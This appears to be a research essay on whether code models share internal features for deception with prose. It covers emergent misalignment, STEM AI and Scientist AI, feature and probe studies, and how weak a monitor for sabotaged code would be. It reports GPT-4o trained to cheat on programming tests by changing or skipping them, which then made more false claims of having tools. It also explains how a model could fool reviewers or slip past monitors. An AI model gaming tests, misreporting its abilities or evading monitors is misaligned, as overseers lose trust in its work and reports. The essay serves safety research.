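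Training on prose can also affect code. *SoK* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on online comments. Toxic comments led to a 34% relative increase in vulnerabilities in the models' code, more than twice the increase from harmless comments, and the code worked as well as before. This fits the idea that a model's character links its prose and its code, since toxic comments are hostile but not necessarily deceptive. The increase after harmless comments suggests that fine-tuning on anything other than code causes some of the added vulnerabilities.

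### A separate feature for lying

In an experiment that bears more directly on deceit, OpenAI's Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real software. Most of these flaws were presumably honest mistakes, and the toxic-persona feature activated only weakly, as we would expect if it depends on bad intent rather than insecurity. But this training quickly made the model incoherent, as did training on harmless human-written data, so the two kinds of vulnerable code aren't fully comparable.

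In the other experiment, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tasks by changing the tests, skipping them or writing in the expected answers. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have. A preliminary search for features behind these false claims found one that is active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering GPT-4o with this feature increased the false claims, while steering with the toxic persona feature did not.

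This is the best evidence from fine-tuning for a link between deceptive code and deceit between people, and it involves a different feature from the one behind most emergent misalignment. The evidence is still indirect because the researchers searched for features using English prompts designed to reveal deception, which made them likely to find a deception feature, and they don't report whether it is active on the cheating code itself. They could check by running the original GPT-4o on the same cheating code after two different requests, one for a working program and one for an example of cheating. A feature that tracks deceit should be more active after the first request.

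## What does the overlap imply for models trained mostly on code?

If code and prose share features for deceit, a model could learn something about deceiving people while it learns to program. That would be a problem for efforts to make AI safer by building systems that are highly skilled in a narrow technical field but learn too little about people to manipulate them. Programming looks like a good field for such a system, because a computer can check much of the work by running it. However, today's code models also learn from a great deal of prose, so any concept of deceit they have may not come from code.

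### The case for AI that knows little about people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged safety researchers to work more on systems that do not model human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Their main concern is that human models make a system's work harder to audit independently. They imagine a powerful AI that designs public transport for a new city, with human reviewers checking the design before it is built. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the AI knows a lot about transport and little about the reviewers. But if the AI has also learned what people approve of, the design may look good only because it suits the reviewers.

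A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and a fraction *q* of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times q}$$

With *q* at 0.1, this is 69%. If the AI learns what impresses reviewers and *q* rises to 0.6, it falls to 27%, even though the designs are no worse. The same applies to code review, where a model that knows which lines reviewers tend to skim can more easily get a second password into a login routine.

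Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an AI built with mistakes could do more harm if it knows a lot about people, because modelling people and manipulating them require much the same knowledge.

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a more specific version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. The hope is that a model that never thinks about people would be worse at tricking them and easier to stop from acting against them. Hubinger doesn't expect this training to give the model good goals.

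Hubinger points out two weaknesses of STEM AI. A model that reasons only about its own subject could still create another model that reasons about people. This seems especially relevant to programming, where writing code to train other models is an ordinary task. STEM AI also couldn't help align other AI systems with human interests, because its safety depends on not reasoning about humans, so it might speed up technology without making later AI any safer.

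Later discussion of the proposal has put more weight on oversight. An AI needs to think about a person both to help them and to manipulate them, so its internal activity might look similar in both cases. Checking whether it is thinking about people at all could be easier than telling the two apart. But human feedback is a convenient way to train AI on tasks that are hard to specify, and it teaches the AI about people, especially if people judge its reasoning as well as its results. A very capable system with goals of its own might also learn about people later, so its ignorance would protect us only for a while.

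Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Security code contains much more. Login routines exist because people lie about who they are, and spam filters because people lie about what they are sending. A model could learn to write both without understanding lies, but this kind of code is much more closely tied to human deception than theorem proving is.

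### What "mostly code" means

*SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data of two families of code models. Code Llama received 500 billion tokens of code-specific training on top of Llama 2, a general language model, and Qwen2.5-Coder received 5.5 trillion. The developers describe the mix of training data in their reports.

| Model | Starting point | Code | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
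| Code Llama, 7 to 34 billion parameters (Meta) | Llama 2, a general model | 85% | 8% discussion of code, such as questions and answers; 7% ordinary text |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5, a general model | 70% | 20% text, 10% mathematics |
| StarCoder2 (BigCode, an open research project) | None, trained from scratch | Most of the data | Issue threads, pull requests (proposed changes with discussion), documentation and some general text |

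These percentages understate the amount of prose, because source code includes comments. They also leave out the data used to train the starting models. Code Llama started from Llama 2, which Meta had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, most of them English text. Across both stages, code makes up well under a third of Code Llama's training data.

Only 8% of Code Llama's data discusses code, but that comes to 40 billion tokens, or roughly 300,000 novels. None of the three models is close to STEM AI, although StarCoder2 is the closest because it wasn't built on a general model.

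### Learning about deceit from the prose around code

Programmers often write about deception. An issue thread might accuse a maintainer of slipping malicious code into a package, and an advisory might explain how a fake update tricked users into installing it. Representing who misled whom helps a model predict the next comment in such a thread. A model could therefore learn a concept of deceiving people without reading any fiction, though that concept would probably cover fake updates better than infidelity.

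There is some evidence that prose shapes what code models represent, but none of it concerns deceit. Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*, studied CodeBERT, an early code model. They used solutions to 255 programming problems and asked whether CodeBERT represents two programs as similar when descriptions of their problems are similar. If $C_i$ is CodeBERT's representation of program *i*, and $S_i$ is the representation of its description by BERT, a model for ordinary text, they calculated

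$$D^{\text{code}}_{ij} = 1 - \rho(C_i, C_j), \qquad D^{\text{text}}_{ij} = 1 - \rho(S_i, S_j)$$

for every pair, where *ρ* is a rank correlation. Their score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

The score was low in every layer of the original CodeBERT model. It rose after the researchers fine-tuned the model to match programs with descriptions, even with few examples. When the model received the description along with the code, the score was up to 500% higher than with code alone.

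That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compared CodeBERT's representations with representations of the same descriptions. Some of the increase could come from the description passing straight through the model. Fine-tuning also raised the score about equally for correct and incorrect programs, which suggests CodeBERT had mostly learned what a program is about rather than what it does.

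Diera and colleagues compared programming languages with English and found that the same four were closest to English in Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarEncoder, a 145-million-parameter model that was not built on a general one. A model can evidently learn a similar arrangement of code and English without starting from a text-trained model, at least at this coarse level.

No dictionary-learning study appears to have tested a code-only model, or even StarCoder2, for features that respond to deception in prose. The obvious next step would be to search StarCoder2 for features that respond to lies in issue threads, then test those features on stories and code backdoors. A strictly code-only model would be hard to test because it wouldn't have learned English. If no feature responded to a story about deception, the model might lack the concept or only the vocabulary. Researchers could teach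 such a model some plain English that contains no deceit, then measure how quickly it learns to recognise a lie. A model trained on code without backdoors would provide a comparison.

If the concept comes from the prose around code, a developer who wants a model that knows little about people would have to remove issue threads, advisories and many comments. The model would lose much of what helps it connect code with what people want the code to do.

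### A pattern that involves no people

A model might instead learn only that some code does something other than what it declares. For example, a function called "sort_names" might sort a list and then delete a file. Recognising this mismatch helps the model predict what happens when the program runs, and doesn't require a concept of a victim or a liar. A feature for this pattern would respond to backdoors, but also to outdated comments and carelessly named functions. It might even respond to a story about a mislabelled tin of peaches but not to the spy novel.

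This would be the best outcome for the proposal to keep AI ignorant of people. The model could still hide a function, perhaps because hidden functions had passed more tests in training, but it would be bad at predicting which excuse a reviewer would believe.

This is plausible because models often seem to recognise faulty code by patterns even simpler than a mismatch. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small general model, on 236 vulnerable functions and 236 safe ones. Several of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, focused more strongly on safe code. The researchers concluded that the model mainly classifies code as vulnerable when these "safety detectors" are inactive, which would not require a concept of an attack or an attacker.

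The same study found 20 neurons that were more active on vulnerable code, and switching them off halved the model's accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities. The model therefore doesn't rely only on the absence of signs of safety. Function length may also affect the results. The vulnerable functions produced 25,000–220,000 active units per layer, compared with 5,000–15,000 for safe ones. One activation in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so these totals are presumably summed over many tokens and grow with the length of the function. If the vulnerable functions were longer, a head that seems to detect safety might partly detect short code.

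SAE features for bugs seem similarly shallow. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used features from two general models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, to distinguish faulty Java functions from repaired ones. Their best F1 scores on three datasets were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of bugs found), and a perfect detector scores 1. The 0.89 comes from the smallest dataset, which has 90 bugs, only a fifth of them for testing. One feature they highlight responds to parts of conditional statements and is in Gemma's first layer, where activations mostly reflect individual tokens.

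Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that predict whether Gemma 2 2B is about to solve a programming problem correctly. Their best feature for predicting incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821, compared with 0.504 for the best feature predicting correct code. They conclude that the model detects errors as anomalies but has no comparable signal for correctness.

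I think the difference mostly reflects how often the model failed. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than chance. The second feature was right 36.2% of the time when it predicted correct code, so presumably no more than about 36% of all the programs were correct. Predicting "wrong" every time would then give an F1 of at least 0.78. The error feature comes close to doing this. It flagged 98.5% of the wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong.

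These are all general models, so their training data surely included many stories about deceit. The studies show that a model can judge code without using a concept of deceit, but they don't show that it lacks one. The concept may also matter more for code that someone has deliberately disguised, which none of these studies tested separately.

### Do code-specialised models differ?

Shan and colleagues trained SAEs on two code-specialised models and two general ones, so the two types can be compared directly. The table shows results for the SAEs trained without vulnerability labels. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

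| Model | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B (general) | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Specialising in code made almost no difference. All four models did well on BigVul, a dataset with known labelling problems, and poorly on PreciseBugs, where the test used only code from after January 2023. SAEs that learned from the labels did better, but still reached at most 0.12 on PreciseBugs. These features do not seem to represent a general understanding of what makes code dangerous.

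Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found clearer structure by comparing directions in the models' activations. They showed each model a secure and an insecure version of a program, labelled (A) and (B), and recorded the model's activation after each possible answer. They then subtracted the average activation for insecure answers from the average for secure ones to get a direction for code security. The table shows cosine similarities between the security directions for different programming languages, and between the Python security direction and the directions for two other concepts.

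| Directions compared | Llama 2 | Code Llama | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security in Python and C/C++ | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Security in Python and Java | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Security in C/C++ and Java | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Security and correctness, both in Python | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Security and hallucination (making things up) | −0.21 | −0.31 | Not reported |

The security direction is similar across programming languages in all three models, so it doesn't just track the syntax of one language. The direction also influences what models write. In Llama 3.1, moving along it switched a database query between a safe version and one vulnerable to SQL injection.

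The last row is the closest comparison in these studies between a fault in code and a fault in prose. The hallucination direction presumably points towards making things up, so the negative values mean that insecure code and invented answers lie partly in the same direction. A similarity of 0.31 is about 20 times the typical spread for random directions in a space of this size. But hallucination isn't deceit, and both directions come from multiple-choice questions with one bad answer. They might overlap only because each includes something like "this is the worse option".

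### Inheriting the concept from a general model

Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder may have inherited a concept of deceit from the models they were built on. Llama 2 was trained on a vast amount of ordinary English, and nothing in Code Llama's later training was designed to remove what Llama 2 had learned. Meta made ordinary text 7% of that later training data to help the model keep its language skills.

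The table fits this explanation. Llama 2 already had a security direction that was similar across languages, and the pattern is stronger in Code Llama. But Wendlinger and colleagues compared directions within each model, not between the two, so their results don't prove inheritance. A researcher could check by taking a direction for lying from Llama 2 and testing whether it still separates lies from honest answers in Code Llama.

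Tahimic and Cheng did a similar check for code correctness and found that some features from the base version of Gemma 2 kept their effects in the chat version. Features could change more in a code model, however, because chat training is usually much lighter than training on 500 billion tokens of code. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on insecure code made some of its prose answers misaligned, which shows a link between its code and its prose but not where the link came from.

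Comparing Code Llama with StarCoder2 could help show whether code models inherit a feature for deceit from a general model or learn it from the prose around code. If both had the feature, StarCoder2's could not have come from a general model. Unfortunately, Wendlinger and colleagues don't report the comparison with hallucination for some models, including StarCoder2.

The two models with general bases seem most likely to have inherited the feature from those bases, because that explanation doesn't require code to teach the concept. If so, anyone who wants a narrow programming system would have to train it from scratch, which is expensive and gives up the general model's understanding of instructions. They would also still have to deal with the prose in issue threads and comments.

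### Knowing about deception and being disposed to deceive

A model can represent deception without being deceptive, as Templeton and colleagues argued about Claude 3 Sonnet. A code reviewer needs to know how people hide backdoors, and a spam filter needs some representation of fraudulent messages. Deceiving someone deliberately also requires a reason and the ability to do it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world and answer questions about it, without goals of its own. It would represent that people can lie or be mistaken, so that it could distinguish what someone wrote from what is true. In this design, a concept of deceit makes the system more trustworthy. A system without one might accept every comment in a program as true and miss a backdoor in the code.

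STEM AI aims for safety by limiting a system's knowledge rather than its goals, so a system with harmful goals might still acquire the knowledge it lacks. Scientist AI limits goals instead, but a system designed to have none might develop some during training and already have the knowledge to pursue them.

But the distinction doesn't fully answer Kumar and Garrabrant, because their argument about audits doesn't depend on a disposition to deceive. If people reward a coding model for programs that look right to them, it may learn to write some programs that look right but aren't. A model that has more information about reviewers can do this better, even if it never represents its behavior as deceptive.

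### Could a monitor trained on prose watch over code?

If a code model used the same direction to represent lies in prose and sabotage in code, a developer could fit a probe on thousands of English lies and run it on the code the model writes. This would be useful because lies in prose are easy to collect and label, while deliberately sabotaged programs are rare and their authors seldom admit to them.

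Whether a probe trained on English lies would work on code depends on where the model's concept of deception came from. It is most likely to work in a model such as Code Llama, which presumably inherited a broad concept of deceit and then learned about code in detail. If a model represents only a mismatch between what code is declared to do and what it does, the probe would have no suitable feature to detect, and the developer would need labelled programs.

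Even with a shared direction, the signal could be weak. Shan and colleagues found that in the later layers of their models, the difference between the average activations for vulnerable and safe code was less than 5% of the length of the overall average activation. The difference was easier to detect in earlier layers, so a monitor that reads only the last layer could miss much of it.

False alarms would be a bigger problem. In the PrimeVul test, where one function in 45 was vulnerable, the label-free SAE on Code Llama found 29% of the vulnerable functions, and 14% of its alarms were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe functions. If only one function in 10,000 contained a backdoor, a monitor with the same error rates would raise more than 1,300 false alarms for every backdoor it found. It could help people decide which code to review first, but it couldn't block code on its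 own.

### Filtering out deception while keeping security skills

The most direct way to keep a model from learning about deceit is to filter its training data. Shared features make this harder, because the same texts may teach both deceit and security.

| Source of the concept | What a filter would have to remove | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prose around code | Advisories, issue threads and comments that describe tricks or attackers | Much of the explicit teaching about security |
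| Mismatch between what code declares and does | Programs with hidden or misdescribed behaviour | Practice at recognising backdoors and misleading code |
| General base model | Fiction, news and conversation about deceit, before the base model is trained | A new base model that understands people less well |

Filters also make mistakes. Suppose 40 million of Code Llama's 40 billion tokens of discussion about code (0.1%) describe someone deceiving someone else. A filter that catches 99% of this text would miss 400,000 tokens, about as much as three novels. If it also removed 1% of the harmless discussion, that would be about 400 million more tokens, ten times as much as the filter was meant to remove. Many of those would probably come from legitimate writing about security, which uses the same words.

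A developer could instead train on everything and remove a direction from the finished model. This damages any concept whose direction overlaps with the removed one. If two directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, removing one also removes a fraction *c*² of the other's squared length. For the security and correctness directions, that fraction is less than 1% in Llama 2 but 9% in StarCoder2 and 19% in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, where the similarity is 0.44. If deceit overlaps with security to a similar degree, removing the deceit direction from a code model would also remove some knowledge of security.

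Performance can fall much further than these percentages suggest. When Tahimic and Cheng removed the direction of a feature associated with correct code from Gemma 2 2B, 83.6% of its previously correct programs became incorrect, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control feature's direction. Nobody seems to have removed a deceit direction from a code model and measured both how well it still recognises lies and how well it still finds backdoors.

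For a programming assistant, I think monitoring is the more promising use of shared features. Users describe what they want in English and expect the assistant to recognise malicious code, so it needs much of the knowledge that a filter would remove. Filtering makes more sense for a system that works on self-contained problems, such as proving theorems, because it doesn't need issue threads or knowledge of users and attackers.
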